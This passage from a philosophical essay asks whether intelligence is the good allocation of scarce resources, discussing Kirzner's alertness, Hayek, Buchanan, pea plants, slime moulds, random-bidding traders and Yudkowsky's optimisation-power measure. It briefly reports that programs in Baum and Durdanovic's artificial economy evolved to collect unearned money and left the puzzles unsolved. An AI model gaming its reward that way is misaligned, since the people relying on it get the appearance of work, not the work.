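A defender of the allocation account can accept most of these claims about learning and describe learning as investment. Suppose Crusoe catches four fish a day by hand. If he spent three days learning to make and use a net, he would catch none in that time and ten a day afterwards. Over ten days he would catch 70 fish instead of 40, but over four days he would catch 10 instead of 16. Learning gets him more fish only if he stays longer than five days, and someone who kept learning new methods of fishing and never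 fished would starve. On this view, Ana, Ben and the Resilient Expert differ in what they invested and how long they had to benefit from it, and we don't need a separate ability to learn to explain their intelligence.

The weakness of the argument is that Crusoe needs to know about the three days and the ten fish. If he has never seen a net, he cannot compare its return with that of fishing by hand. He could experiment, but to decide how long, he would also need some idea of what he might find. Evolution can supply the first guesses, as it does for the mental rules that Lieder and Griffiths describe, but Crusoe can correct outdated guesses only by learning. The priorities by which NARS divides its time also come from experience.

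The rule learner and the noise memoriser, for example, have the same memory and use the same energy. An allocation theorist can correctly say that the noise memoriser wasted its only bit of storage. But to avoid the waste, it would have had to discover which bit affected its safety, and it could not have done that through careful allocation alone.

Learning also depends on allocation, because a finite learner can't study everything and has to choose what to observe before it knows what the observation is worth. In people and in machines like NARS, the two are probably always mixed, but in simpler cases one can occur without the other. The insect allocates well without learning anything. In Legg and Hutter's simplest environment, an agent discovers that it should always send a 1, and has nothing to allocate. If learning were only investment, this discovery would count for no more than its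 return. Most people would see at least the beginnings of intelligence in the discovery itself, and would hesitate to say the same of the insect's fixed timetable.

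## The objection that intelligence discovers ends and means

The economist Israel Kirzner also used the example of Crusoe and the fishing net, in a criticism of how economists describe decisions. Friedrich Hayek and James Buchanan made related criticisms. None of them proposed a definition of intelligence, but if dividing known means among known ends is the easy part of a decision, the allocation account defines intelligence by that part.

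### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, imagines someone who has all the relevant information, a fixed set of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means. The remaining problem is "purely one of logic", because the best use of the means already follows from the assumptions. Dividing Crusoe's logs was a problem of this kind. Once the table listed what each log was worth in the fire and in the fence, finding the best division required only addition.

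Hayek argued that nobody has such a table for a whole society. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling empty or half-empty tramp steamers, cargo ships without fixed routes. The shipper knows which ships have room this week, but a central planner doesn't. Statistics would not help the planner much, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek thought this kind of knowledge was as useful to society as knowledge of better techniques, and that prices put it to use. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, although hardly any of them know why it became scarce. A market can therefore allocate well without clever traders.

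This objection applies to treating a society as one allocator, and less directly to a single mind. Hayek accepted the logic of allocation for a single mind. He added that even someone who knew everything about a small economy would give each resource a number reflecting its value in all its uses, and would consult those numbers after each change rather than rethink the whole plan.

The student with ten hours to revise history and chemistry could do the same. At the best division, a little more time on either subject added about 1.6 marks an hour. If a teacher offers 0.3 marks for a six-minute quiz, the student can accept without recalculating, since the quiz earns three marks an hour.

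The student still has to know how many marks each hour of revision will bring. Hayek wrote that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change", and change makes such estimates out of date. Someone then has to find new estimates, and dividing the hours correctly according to the old ones won't help.

### Choice as computation

Buchanan criticized Robbins in *What Should Economists Do?*, an address published in 1964. According to the economist Alain Marciano on the website Econlib, Buchanan thought Robbins's definition reduced choice to something "purely mechanical". In a passage quoted on the blog The Dangerous Economist (2022), Buchanan presents this as a paradox. If I know exactly what I want, "a computer can make all of my choices for me" and I have nothing left to decide, but if I don't, no computer can work out my preferences, because they do not yet exist.

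Buchanan thought Crusoe's problems on the island were computational, and remained so if Crusoe treated Friday as part of the landscape. In his view, a new kind of behaviour began only when the two men traded or reached an agreement. Kirzner disagreed, pointing out that people look for trades partly to avoid wasting what they have, so Robbins's definition covers trade as well.

The first half of Buchanan's paradox does little to weaken the allocation account. In principle, choosing a chess move is also only computation, yet people regard good chess as a sign of intelligence because no real player has time to compute everything. Buchanan may be right that a person with fixed preferences makes no genuine choices, but working out what those preferences require can still be very difficult.

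The second half of the paradox is more serious, because someone without settled preferences has no standard by which an allocation could be good or bad. But Sugden, in *What should economists do now?*, reads Buchanan as accepting that models of people as maximisers can help to predict behaviour, while denying that they show what markets are for.

### Noticing what nobody has listed

Klein (1999), in *Discovery and the Deepself*, explains Kirzner's objection with a short story by Somerset Maugham. A church verger, or caretaker, leaves his job because he cannot read or write and refuses to learn. He walks down a long street looking for a cigarette, finds no shop that sells them, and realises that a tobacconist would do well there. He opens one and makes a small fortune. He had not been considering careers when he had the idea. Another smoker could have walked down the same street and concluded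 only that it was a bad place to buy cigarettes.

Kirzner calls the tendency to notice such opportunities "alertness". Before people can allocate anything, they must see a situation as containing certain ends and means, and Kirzner thinks economists ignore how people come to see it that way. His purest example is Crusoe's net, because Crusoe gets the idea for the net by seeing a new use for what he already knows, without learning anything new about the island.

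Kirzner insists that alertness is not a resource. People do not decide to use it on one opportunity instead of another, and noticing one does not stop them from noticing the next. He calls it costless, and Klein explains that he means the idea of cost does not apply to it. If this is right, alertness falls outside the allocation account.

Kirzner also uses alertness to explain the mistake of overlooking free information in plain sight. Suppose a baker of apple pies walks past a shop with a sign offering apples for $1 and buys identical apples next door for $2. The baker will later feel foolish, which would be strange if every failure to notice something were a sensible way to save attention.

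### What a discovery is worth

Noticing something new can greatly change how many marks the student gains from the ten hours. Suppose the student thinks of a new way to revise history that doubles the value of *x* hours from 6√*x* marks to 12√*x*, while *y* hours of chemistry are still worth 8√*y*.

| Division of the ten hours | Marks with the old method | Marks with the new method |
|---|---|---|
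| All on chemistry | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Equal split | 31.3 | 44.7 |
| Best division for that method | 31.6 | 45.6 |

A student who finds the new method and splits the time in half without optimising earns 44.7 marks, while a student who divides the time perfectly but lacks the method earns 31.6. Finding the method adds over 13 marks to the score from an equal split, and perfecting the division afterwards adds less than one. A student who finds the method but keeps the division that was best before, with 3.6 hours on history, earns 43.0 marks, which is less than the equal split now earns.

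Discovery comes out ahead in this example because an equal split was already nearly perfect. In other cases, knowing where to put the hours can matter more than a new idea about how to use them. In the more lopsided case, where history was worth 1√*x* and chemistry 10√*y*, the best division earned 31.8 marks. Doubling the value of history and splitting the time equally would earn only 26.8.

The first row of the table also shows that a discovery is worth nothing to someone who gives it no time. Nicolai Foss and Peter Klein (2010) criticise Kirzner on similar grounds. They give discovery little importance and describe entrepreneurship as action under uncertainty. Maugham's verger had to put money into a shop before he could know whether anyone would come in, and many people who notice a promising street never open a shop there.

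### Searching as an investment

A defender of the allocation account can reply that discoveries are a return on resources spent searching. In 1961 the economist George Stigler treated the search for information as an investment. Klein quotes his remark that between ignorance and omniscience, "seldom can a trader afford to take the entire trip". Suppose half the shops in a town sell a lamp for $2 and the other half for $3. A shopper who visits one shop pays $2.50 on average. The lower of two prices averages $2.25, and the lowest of three about $2.13. If each visit costs ten cents' worth of time and the shopper decides in advance how many to make, the third is worth making, but a fourth would save only about six cents. It is therefore reasonable for the shopper to stop after three visits without knowing the lowest price in town.

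The student can reason in the same way about whether to spend an hour looking for a better method. The remaining nine hours can earn up to 43.3 marks if the search succeeds and 30.0 if it fails, compared with 31.6 for not searching. The search is worthwhile if its chance of success is more than about 12%. On this view, the 13 marks are a return on allocating one hour well, so the account covers discovery too.

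Kirzner answers that the student can do this sum only after conceiving of the method. Kirzner (1997), in *Entrepreneurial Discovery and the Competitive Market Process*, distinguishes deliberate search from noticing opportunities that were "entirely unsuspected". Teraji (2021), in *Entrepreneurship, discovery and search*, sharpens this distinction by separating lack of information from lack of awareness. The shopper lacks information, because they know that every shop has a price but haven't seen most of them. Before he thinks of the net, Crusoe lacks awareness, and he can't judge what removing that lack would be worth because he doesn't know that anything is missing.

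This goes a little too far. Someone can budget for surprises without knowing what they will be. If one in five of the hours the student has spent asking other students for advice led to an improvement this large, another hour is probably worth spending, even if the student can't predict the advice. Organisations that pay for open-ended research make similar bets.

But a budget explains only how long somebody looks. Two students could spend the same hour on the same past papers, and only one might notice that every essay question is a variation on one of four themes. Most people would call that student more intelligent, though both allocated their time identically. An allocation theorist might answer that this student directed attention to better places, as chess experts do when they think about the right moves. That will sometimes be true, but it is hard to see how it could explain the net,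 since Crusoe was already looking at the fish, the vines and his own hands.

In *Hayek and the Machines*, Caton (2025) discusses a version of this dispute that involves computers. Kirzner had complained that even the people in Hayek's theory were maximisers of Robbins's kind, because Hayek did not specify what they wanted or what they could do. Caton replies that Hayek's people learn, and compares them to programs that must learn how their environment responds while working out what to do. Such programs discover something, so a program can both maximise and discover. But Caton also notes that a model may assign some changes zero probability. A program that plans with such a model will not search for ways to bring those changes about, however well it allocates its time. Caton warns against reducing human decisions to what such models can represent.

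### Luck, or a deeper level of the mind

Harold Demsetz, another economist, accepted that people sometimes come across opportunities they weren't looking for, like a driller who strikes oil while looking for water. He called this luck. If he was right, Kirzner's objection fails, because a definition of intelligence doesn't need to include luck. Demsetz added that staying alert takes time that a person could use for something else, because it requires keeping an open and responsive frame of mind.

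Kirzner denied that noticing opportunities was luck and argued that people tend to notice what it is in their interest to notice. Anecdotes about vergers and castaways can't settle the question. Benjamin Klein, reviewing Kirzner in 1975, complained that he offered no clearly stated, refutable propositions. One such proposition could be that among people with the same time, information and background knowledge, some repeatedly notice more than others. Luck alone would not produce a lasting difference.

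Stigler had a related worry about explanations that appeal to effort or oversight, and joked that the Romans could have discovered America if they had only tried hard enough. But the claim that every oversight is a sensible saving of attention is just as hard to refute.

Daniel Klein tries to reconcile the two sides using *The Society of Mind* (1986), in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky describes the mind as many simple processes that have little information about one another. In Klein's version of the story, one part of the verger's mind is looking for cigarettes while another reviews what he is doing and what he needs, including a new job. When he finds no tobacconist on the street, the reviewing part connects this with his need for work. That part reaches the idea through ordinary searching, but the verger is aware only of the cigarette hunt, so the idea seems to him to come from nowhere.

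This account reintroduces scarcity. To reach the verger's awareness, the idea has to interrupt his search for a cigarette. A mind that allows constant interruptions works slowly and loses its place, while one that allows very few will overlook obvious opportunities. Even an open mind has to choose how to explore. Klein imagines a room with eight doors, each leading to another room with more doors, and a person who has the energy to open only eight. Going from room to room may lead to a remarkable idea far from the start, but risks missing a good one next door. Opening all eight doors in the first room would find the nearby idea but leave no energy to reach the distant one. So alertness may have an opportunity cost after all, in a part of the mind that a person doesn't observe.

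Klein nevertheless thinks that Kirzner's point survives. He argues that if a deeper process explains each flash of insight, something must guide that process too, and at the deepest level there must be some noticing that nothing else directs. This resembles the regress of thinking about how to think, which Lieder and Griffiths stopped by appealing to rules already supplied by evolution and experience. Here too, the deepest level may be an inherited habit of paying attention to food, faces or gaps in a row of shops. Such a habit would explain the noticing, but nobody allocates it, and people who differ in it could differ in what they discover. Klein's evidence is a theory of the mind and a fictional verger, so he shows that the two views are compatible, not that people's minds work this way.

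### Who chooses the ends

The net, the tobacco shop and the new way of revising are all means. Ends raise a separate problem because the allocation account takes them as given. A man who devotes his life to owning every bus ticket ever printed could allocate his resources perfectly, and so could a poisoner who budgets carefully for time, money and the risk of arrest. These cases raise the question of whether judging and revising ends is part of intelligence or of something else, such as wisdom.

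Aristotle defended the second answer. He distinguished cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, from practical wisdom, which also requires the goal to be good. The allocation account would then define cleverness, and the poisoner would be clever without being wise. Separating the two is also useful in practice, because an intelligence test that gave people lower scores for bad goals would partly measure how far they agreed with its author. Researchers who want to know about an AI system's values can test them separately.

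A contributor to a discussion published by Liberty Fund (2017) supports the first answer, comparing a person who only maximises in Robbins's sense to a machine that executes a plan according to its preferences and "cannot establish purposes". Laera, who criticises neutrality about ends, similarly denies that ultimate ends lie beyond rational examination. Rizzo (2014), developing Buchanan's ideas, describes choosing as "a process of invention and self-creation", in which people create their preferences as they go along.

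When people seem to revise an end, they are often learning about means. Suppose the student is revising chemistry to get into medical school and realises, after a week of shadowing a doctor, that the work would be miserable. Medicine was a means to a satisfying life, and the student has learned that it is a poor means. Both sides can agree that this takes intelligence. They disagree only about ends wanted for their own sake, and Aristotle's division seems better there. The poisoner may understand every consequence of the murder and still want to commit it, so calling him unintelligent would misdescribe what is wrong with him.

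Ends that don't yet exist are harder for the allocation account to deal with than bad ones. In a passage quoted on the blog Cafe Hayek (2011), Buchanan describes someone "investing in becoming a different person", who will have different preferences after acquiring knowledge and wisdom. An eighteen-year-old might give ten years to the violin and by twenty-eight care much more about having children and a garden. Those years were well spent by the earlier preferences but badly spent by the later ones, and the allocation account gives no reason to use one set over the other.

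Smaller changes cause the same problem. Sugden describes a large body of evidence that people's economic decisions vary with features of the situation that have no plausible bearing on their welfare. An economist can avoid the problem by defining what people prefer as whatever they choose, but then nobody could choose badly, and "allocating well" would mean nothing. A defender of the allocation account could instead apply it only where people's ends are already settled. It would then cover how the student divides ten hours between two exams, but not how an eighteen-year-old with no settled wishes decides whether to take up the violin.

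## Plants, slime moulds and markets that allocate well

A pea plant needs much the same light, water and nutrients all its life, and it can divide its growth well among different places without a brain. Some markets also allocate goods almost perfectly even though none of the traders is trying to do well. Most people would not call the plant or the market intelligent. If they are right, intelligence cannot be defined as good allocation alone.

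### Pea plants between two pots

In *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*, Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016) grew pea plants with their roots split between two pots. Any root a plant grew in one pot used material that could have gone into the other. In a preliminary experiment, according to Oxford University's *Not so pea-brained after all!*, the plants grew more roots in the pot with more nutrients. The researchers then gave both pots the same average nutrient concentration, but kept it steady in one and varied it in the other. Ashley Taylor reported in *The Scientist* that the plants grew for three months before the team weighed the roots in each pot.

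Which pot should get more roots depends on how much the plant needs. Oxford University compares the plant to a stranded traveller who can take $800 or toss a coin for $1,000. The toss is worth only $500 on average, but if the fare home is $900, only the toss can get the traveller home. If the fare were $700, the traveller should take the $800. Similarly, a plant that is short of nutrients may do well only if the variable pot happens to supply plenty of them, while a well-supplied plant has little to gain from variation.

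The plants did what this reasoning predicts. They grew more roots in the variable pot when the average concentration was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the steady pot when it was 0.15 or higher. In earlier experiments, reported in *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice* (Shemesh, Arbiv and colleagues, 2010), peas also put more growth into roots whose soil was improving, even when their other roots were in richer soil.

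These results do not show that a plant compares its two pots. Dener and colleagues point out that nitrogen has non-linear effects on single roots and on the whole plant, which may explain some of the results even if plants evolved no mechanism for dealing with variation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that root growth equals the square of the concentration when nutrients are scarce. A steady concentration of 2 then produces growth of 4, while one that alternates between 1 and 3 produces an average of 5. If growth equals the square root of the concentration when nutrients are plentiful, a steady 25 produces 5, while alternating between 1 and 49 produces an average of 4. The plant would grow more roots in the variable pot when nutrients were scarce and fewer when they were plentiful, even though each root responded only to the soil around it.

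Kacelnik said the team did not conclude that plants are intelligent in the sense used for people and other animals, though he would model their decisions as he would an intelligent agent's. The plant's simple mechanism can't exclude it under the allocation account, because the criterion is how well a system allocates. The account also has to allow for allocation without calculation, since people allocate much of their attention that way.

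### A slime mould's network and its choices

A defender could answer that a pea plant in this experiment has only one end, getting nutrients, so dividing its roots is what Robbins calls technique. This answer doesn't work for the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell that spreads out in search of food and then feeds through a network of tubes. Keeping the tubes short saves material, but direct routes move food faster, and spare connections keep the network connected when a tube breaks.

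Tero and colleagues (2010), in *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design*, arranged 36 pieces of food in a dish to match the positions of cities around Tokyo, and placed a slime mould at Tokyo. The mould spread over most of the dish, and after about a day had thinned into tubes joining the pieces of food. In some trials they used bright light, which the mould avoids, to represent mountains, lakes and the sea. They then compared the mould's networks with the region's railways, measuring length and travel distance relative to those of the shortest network that joins every city.

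| | Railways | Slime mould |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 1.8 | 1.75 on average |
| Average travel distance | 0.85 | 0.85 on average |
| Chance that one random break cuts off part of the network | 4% | 14% with the light, 20% without it |

The slime mould therefore matched the railways in length and directness, but its networks were much easier to break. Nobody knows whether the railways are the best possible network, so matching them does not prove that the slime mould allocates its material optimally. Tero and colleagues' computer model achieved more protection against breaks for each unit of length than either the slime mould or the railways, with almost the same travel distance.

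In that model, no part of the cell has a map. Each tube changes according to

d*D*/d*t* = |*Q*|^*γ* / (1 + |*Q*|^*γ*) − *D*,

where *D* measures how easily fluid passes through the tube, *Q* is the flow through it, and *γ* determines how sharply the tube responds to flow. With *γ* at 1.8, a tube with a constant flow of 2 settles at a *D* of about 0.78, and one with a constant flow of 0.2 settles at about 0.05. A tenth of the flow thus leaves a tube with about a fifteenth of the capacity. In a real network the narrower tube would then carry even less, and might disappear. A good compromise among three conflicting ends can come from thousands of tubes that each respond only to their own flow.

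The slime mould can also use experience. In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) tested it on a version of the two-armed bandit problem, in which an agent must learn which of two options gives more reward while choosing between them. They found that it compares the options and combines information from repeated sampling. The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* cautions that most of the organism's simpler choices require only movement towards or away from something, such as food or light.

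Slime moulds make some inconsistent choices. The magazine *Discover* describes an experiment in which Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered them a richer food in bright light and a poorer food in the dark. The slime moulds chose each about equally often. When the researchers added a third food that was plainly worse, about 80% went to the poorer food in the dark and about 20% to the richer one in the light. The choices are inconsistent because the third option changed the slime moulds' preference between the first two, although neither of those had changed.

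If a defender denied that slime moulds allocate well because of this inconsistency, the same rule would also exclude people, whose choices change in the same way, as *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes. The rule might admit ant colonies, because colonies of *Temnothorax* ants looking for a nest are immune to the effect in some situations.

Inconsistent choices may not be poor allocation. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) show in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal can make inconsistent choices while getting food as fast as possible, because its current options can indicate what will be available soon. For example, a third food in the dark might mean that more food is hidden in the dark nearby, which would make it less worthwhile to cross bright light. This could explain the slime mould's behaviour, but only a separate test could show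 whether it does.

### The brain's energy

The human brain also has to ration energy. It makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that nerve impulses use so much energy that possibly fewer than 1% of the neurons in the cortex can be very active at the same time. Blood vessels in the brain widen where neurons are working, much as the slime mould's tubes widen where fluid is flowing.

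This is good evidence that scarcity shapes a mind that everybody calls intelligent, but it doesn't show that the mind is intelligent because it allocates energy well. A sleeping person's brain still directs blood to the regions that need it, and two people whose brains do this equally well can differ greatly in what they understand. A defender of the definition can reply that intelligence depends on how people allocate attention and effort, not blood. That seems right, but energy is as scarce as attention and has as many uses, so the definition gives no reason to count one and ignore the other.

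### Traders who bid at random

Hayek thought that prices could put scattered knowledge to use without anyone understanding the whole market. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested how little the traders need to do. Sunder (2022) describes in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* how the experiment grew out of a university course on trading by computer. In the course, six students acted as buyers and six as sellers of an unnamed good. Each buyer knew what a unit was worth to them, and each seller knew what a unit would cost them. In theory, the price should have settled between $82 and $86, where buyers want as many units as sellers will supply. It soon settled in the low eighties, although none of the students knew what the others' units were worth or cost.

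The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked Sunder to enter one. He and Gode wrote a single line of code. A seller's program offered to sell at a random price between the cost of the unit and $200, and a buyer's program bid a random price between zero and the value of the unit. The programs had no memory, did not learn and were not designed to maximize profit. Their only restriction was that they could not propose a trade at a loss.

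The gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and a market's allocative efficiency is the share of all possible gains that the traders achieve. Twelve copies of the one-line program achieved about 99%, almost the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for mistakes in their software and found many, but none that changed the result.

The economist Gary Becker had found part of the explanation in 1962. As Sunder summarises it, consumers who choose at random within their budgets still buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises. If shoppers each divide $12 at random between bread and milk, they spend an average of $6 on bread, which buys six loaves at $1 each but only three at $2. Their purchases respond to scarcity even though none of them is trying to economise.

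The rules of an auction add to this effect. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to one person and less to everyone in a huge crowd. A lottery would almost certainly give it to someone in the crowd. In an auction where people bid at random up to what the painting is worth to them, someone in the crowd will bid close to the crowd's limit, and the $100 buyer wins if they bid more. The table shows how much the painting is worth, on average, to the person who gets it.

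| Value to each person in the crowd | Lottery | Auction with random bids |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $91 |
| $50 | $50 | $75 |
| $90 | $90 | $91 |

If the crowd's limit is $50, the $100 buyer bids more than that half the time, so the item is worth $75 to the winner on average. This is the worst case for the auction. With a lower limit, the crowd rarely wins, and with a higher one, less value is lost when it does, though no bidder has to think about this trade-off. Sunder gives the same lower bound of 75% for such an auction, and 81% when sellers also name prices.

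The auction would be no better than the lottery if people bid at random up to $200, whatever the painting was worth to them. Gode and Sunder treated the limit on bids as part of the market's discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no real market could impose it. An auctioneer would have to find out what the goods were worth to each buyer, then search the buyers and confiscate any money above that amount. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the limit describes how the traders behave, which is to accept only trades that don't make them worse off. If so, the traders contribute more than the name "zero-intelligence" suggests, but their contribution is still small, since a vending machine also doesn't sell below a set price.

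Other critics have shown that random traders are worse than people at finding the right price. The computer scientists Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten argued in 1997 that random traders' average price is close to the theoretical one only when the supply and demand curves are suitably symmetrical. They designed programs that learned to adjust their profit margins instead of trading at random. Suppose twenty sellers can each supply one lamp at a cost of $50, and ten buyers each value a lamp at $100. Competition among the sellers should push the price down to $50. Random traders never trade below $50 and usually trade above it, so their average price stays too high. But if they keep trading until every buyer has a lamp, the allocation is still perfect, and the wrong price affects only how buyers and sellers share the gains.

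Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, found a clearer difference between random and human traders. In an ordinary experiment, the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade early and drop out. This narrows the range of possible prices, so even random prices seem to settle. Brewer and colleagues prevented this by passing each used buying or selling opportunity to another trader, which kept supply and demand constant.

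The researchers ran three sessions, each with 16 students. In one market, theory predicted a price between 55 and 60. The average price fell from 81.2 in the first 100 trades to 63.4 in the last 93, and the variance fell from 85.5 to 6.5. When the researchers changed the values and costs without telling anyone, prices moved towards the new level. Prices did not converge in this way when random traders made about 1.5 million simulated trades.

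Allocation can also suffer when traders don't get repeated chances to draw new random offers, as they do in Gode and Sunder's model. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this feature and finds that avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient, while learning helps a great deal. The 99% result therefore depends on favourable rules. But if intelligence is defined as allocation, it is hard to see why excellent allocation under favourable rules shouldn't count, especially as people also do better with well-designed timetables and budgets.

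### Programs that buy and sell control

Markets can solve puzzles as well as divide existing goods. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, built a puzzle-solving system from many small programs, each with its own money, which bid for the right to make the next moves. In their main test, the system has to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving other blocks one at a time among three stacks.

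The program that bids highest pays its bid to the previous winner and makes its moves. It then receives the next winner's bid, along with any reward for finishing the stack. Suppose a program pays 20 for control and leaves the blocks in a position for which another program pays 25. It earns 5 for improving the position, even though the stack is unfinished. A program that makes the position worse tends to receive less than it paid. Programs that become rich enough create altered copies of themselves, and the system removes any program whose money falls below its starting capital. Each program also pays a small tax on the computation it uses.

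Starting from random code, the system learned to solve almost all problems with stacks of 200 blocks, while competing methods managed at most eight blocks. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube. These results depended on the rules of the market. When Baum and Durdanovic sometimes let lower bidders win, the system never solved problems with more than six blocks. When they let money enter the system without a matching reward from the puzzles, the programs evolved to collect it and left the hard problems unsolved.

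This supports the allocation account more strongly than the random traders do, because the puzzles are hard and solving them required allocating control well. But good allocation wasn't sufficient, because the system also had to discover new programs. Mutation supplied them, and the market selected the useful ones. Without mutation, the auction could only have passed control among the random programs the system started with.

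In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Qu and colleagues apply the idea to language models, which bid for control, pay one another and evolve through selection. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, the team has tested groups of 10 to 17 agents. One group's accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 15.9% to 57%. Since the agents were existing language models, they were much more capable to begin with than Baum and Durdanovic's random code.

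### What a defender can say

One option is to accept that all these systems are intelligent, which lets a defender keep the definition simple. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, similarly describes markets and bureaucracies as artificial intelligences that people built to handle more information than any individual can. He thinks they are better comparisons for AI than human minds are. Studying plants and people together may also be useful, since a theory previously tested on animals correctly predicted where peas would grow their roots.

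But Kacelnik used that theory while denying that plants are intelligent in the ordinary sense, so its success doesn't depend on calling them intelligent. Dener and colleagues also think its predictions fit the evidence from animals poorly. The larger problem is that the definition would move away from the ordinary concept of intelligence. Zoologists made "fish" more useful by excluding whales, but this change would expand "intelligent" to include every plant that divides its roots sensibly. It would also produce strange rankings, probably placing twelve copies of a line of code that achieve 99% of the possible gains above most people in an ordinary week.

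Another option is to credit whatever produced the system. Tero and colleagues attribute the slime mould's good compromises to many rounds of natural selection, and Sunder concludes that "a certain kind of intelligence" seems to be embedded in the rules of markets. Similarly, people already credit a pocket calculator's sums to its engineers.

This is harder to apply when there is no engineer. Evolution has no mind, and Sunder suggests that auctions may have evolved because they helped the societies that used them. The same reasoning would deny people credit for much of their intelligence, since evolution produced the brains they learn and plan with. The reasoning also makes the definition less exact. Baum and Durdanovic wrote the rules of the auction but not the programs that stacked 200 blocks, so a defender would need a way to divide the credit between the researchers and their system. Testing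 would also be harder, because two systems that behaved identically could deserve different scores if their histories differed.

The most promising option is to require flexibility, meaning that an intelligent system must keep allocating well in situations that neither evolution nor a designer prepared it for. Researchers can test this without assuming that only animals with brains will pass. *Continual decision-making dynamics across biological organisms* proposes comparing flexible and inflexible decision rules across distantly related organisms, including those without neurons. For example, an experimenter could grow peas in soil where a rise in nutrients is always followed by a collapse. A plant that kept growing roots wherever nutrients were rising would be following a rule that no longer worked. A plant that gradually stopped would have a better claim to intelligence.

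The requirement makes the definition less exact, because every situation resembles earlier ones in some ways and someone has to decide how new a situation must be. It also fails to exclude the random traders. If every value and cost in their market changed overnight, they would probably allocate about as well the next day, because they don't rely on anything they have learned. To exclude them, a defender has to require that the system change how it allocates in response to its own experience. That makes learning part of the definition, as it did for the insect with inherited rules, and brings the account close to Wang's. Baum and Durdanovic's economy would still qualify, at least for stacking blocks.

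## Whether good allocation can be measured without knowing ends and prices

Gode and Sunder could calculate that their random traders achieved 99% of the possible gains because they had set each unit's value to every buyer and cost to every seller beforehand. Nobody has set such values for a person or an animal. To measure how well one of them allocates, an observer has to find out what it wants and what its resources could have achieved elsewhere, or find a measure that doesn't depend on either. In October 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about how to do this.

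### Optimisation power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed a measure of how well an outcome satisfies an agent's preferences. The observer ranks all possible outcomes by those preferences and counts those at least as good as the actual one. If *k* of the *N* outcomes are at least as good, the agent's optimisation power is log₂(*N*/*k*) bits. An outcome in the best millionth scores about 20 bits.

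Crusoe, for example, can divide his five logs between the fire and the fence in six ways. The best, three for the fire and two for the fence, scores log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. The second best, two for the fire and three for the fence, scores 1.58 bits. Burning all five ranks fifth and scores 0.26 bits.

Yudkowsky used ranks because utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying all of Crusoe's values by five would leave his preferences unchanged, so comparing his average utility with Friday's would be meaningless, but their positions in their own rankings are comparable. But ranks ignore the size of the differences in value, so the second-best division scores a full bit less than the best although it gives up only 3% of the value. The measure also depends entirely on knowing the ends. If Crusoe wants only the fire, burning all the logs scores 2.58 bits instead of 0.26.

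A commenter named Toby objected that a rare result can be easy to produce. Only two strings of ten million bits consist of a single repeated digit, so producing one scores 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power, even though a few lines of code can do it. Composing a pleasant song scores less, because far more strings would play as one. Yudkowsky replied that the repeated digit looks easy because a person sees the short program at once, and that someone trying strings at random would find it harder to produce than the song. Optimisation power therefore measures how rare a result is, not the effort needed to produce it.

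### Hanson's production function

Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Hanson replied that this made little sense. He recommended using a production function from economics, which gives a system's output on a task for each combination of inputs and features. For example, a car maker's production function gives the number of cars it can build with a given number of workers and machines.

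In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits of optimisation in a trillion computing steps and another that achieves 80 bits in two trillion. Both achieve the same number of bits per step, but he accepted that they might not be equally well designed. Their production functions could look like this, with two invented entries added.

| | One trillion steps | Two trillion steps |
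|---|---|---|
| First mind | 40 bits | 45 bits |
| Second mind | 10 bits | 80 bits |

The first mind is much better on the small budget and the second on the large one. The ratio doesn't show this because it measures each mind at a different budget. A production function does show it, but can't be reduced to a single score, so it doesn't settle which mind is more intelligent.

Yudkowsky wanted to recognise intelligence by observation, without presuming what a mind wants, and to compare minds that want different things. He thought production functions would mainly have trouble meeting these two requirements. He also thought inputs and outputs would be hard to add up. One can count computing steps because they are interchangeable, but pieces of information mostly aren't. A second copy of a file adds almost nothing to the first, and if someone writes an essay by drawing on a thousand different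 memories, it is unclear how much of any resource they have used.

Economists usually compare unlike things by their market prices. Yudkowsky objected that this leaves the valuing to investors, and that "a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations". If investors overvalue computer memory, a program that uses a lot of memory will look more wasteful than it is. Market prices also cannot help anyone judge how intelligent the market itself is.

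An observer can infer prices from a system's own choices only by assuming that the system is well designed, which is what the observer wants to find out. By Omohundro's resource balance principle, a well-designed system gets the same marginal return from a resource wherever it uses it, so its trade-offs would show what each resource is worth to it. But if an AI system treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing, memory may really be twice as valuable for its work, or the system may be bad at using processing, and the observer can't tell which from the trade-off alone.

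Yudkowsky conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds have no ranking. One mind would rank above another if it did better with the same resources. This was enough for the comparison he cared about most, between natural selection and human engineers. He estimated that natural selection had run 10⁴⁴ experiments over 3.85 billion years, and thought that human engineers with the same time and number of experiments would produce far better designs.

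### The efficient frontier

Economists developed a tool for such partial orderings in the 1950s. King (1980), in *The Frontier Production Function*, explains how the economist Michael Farrell compared firms by drawing a curve through those that use the least input per unit of output. This curve is the efficient frontier, the set of systems whose output no other system, or mixture of systems, matches while using less of every resource.

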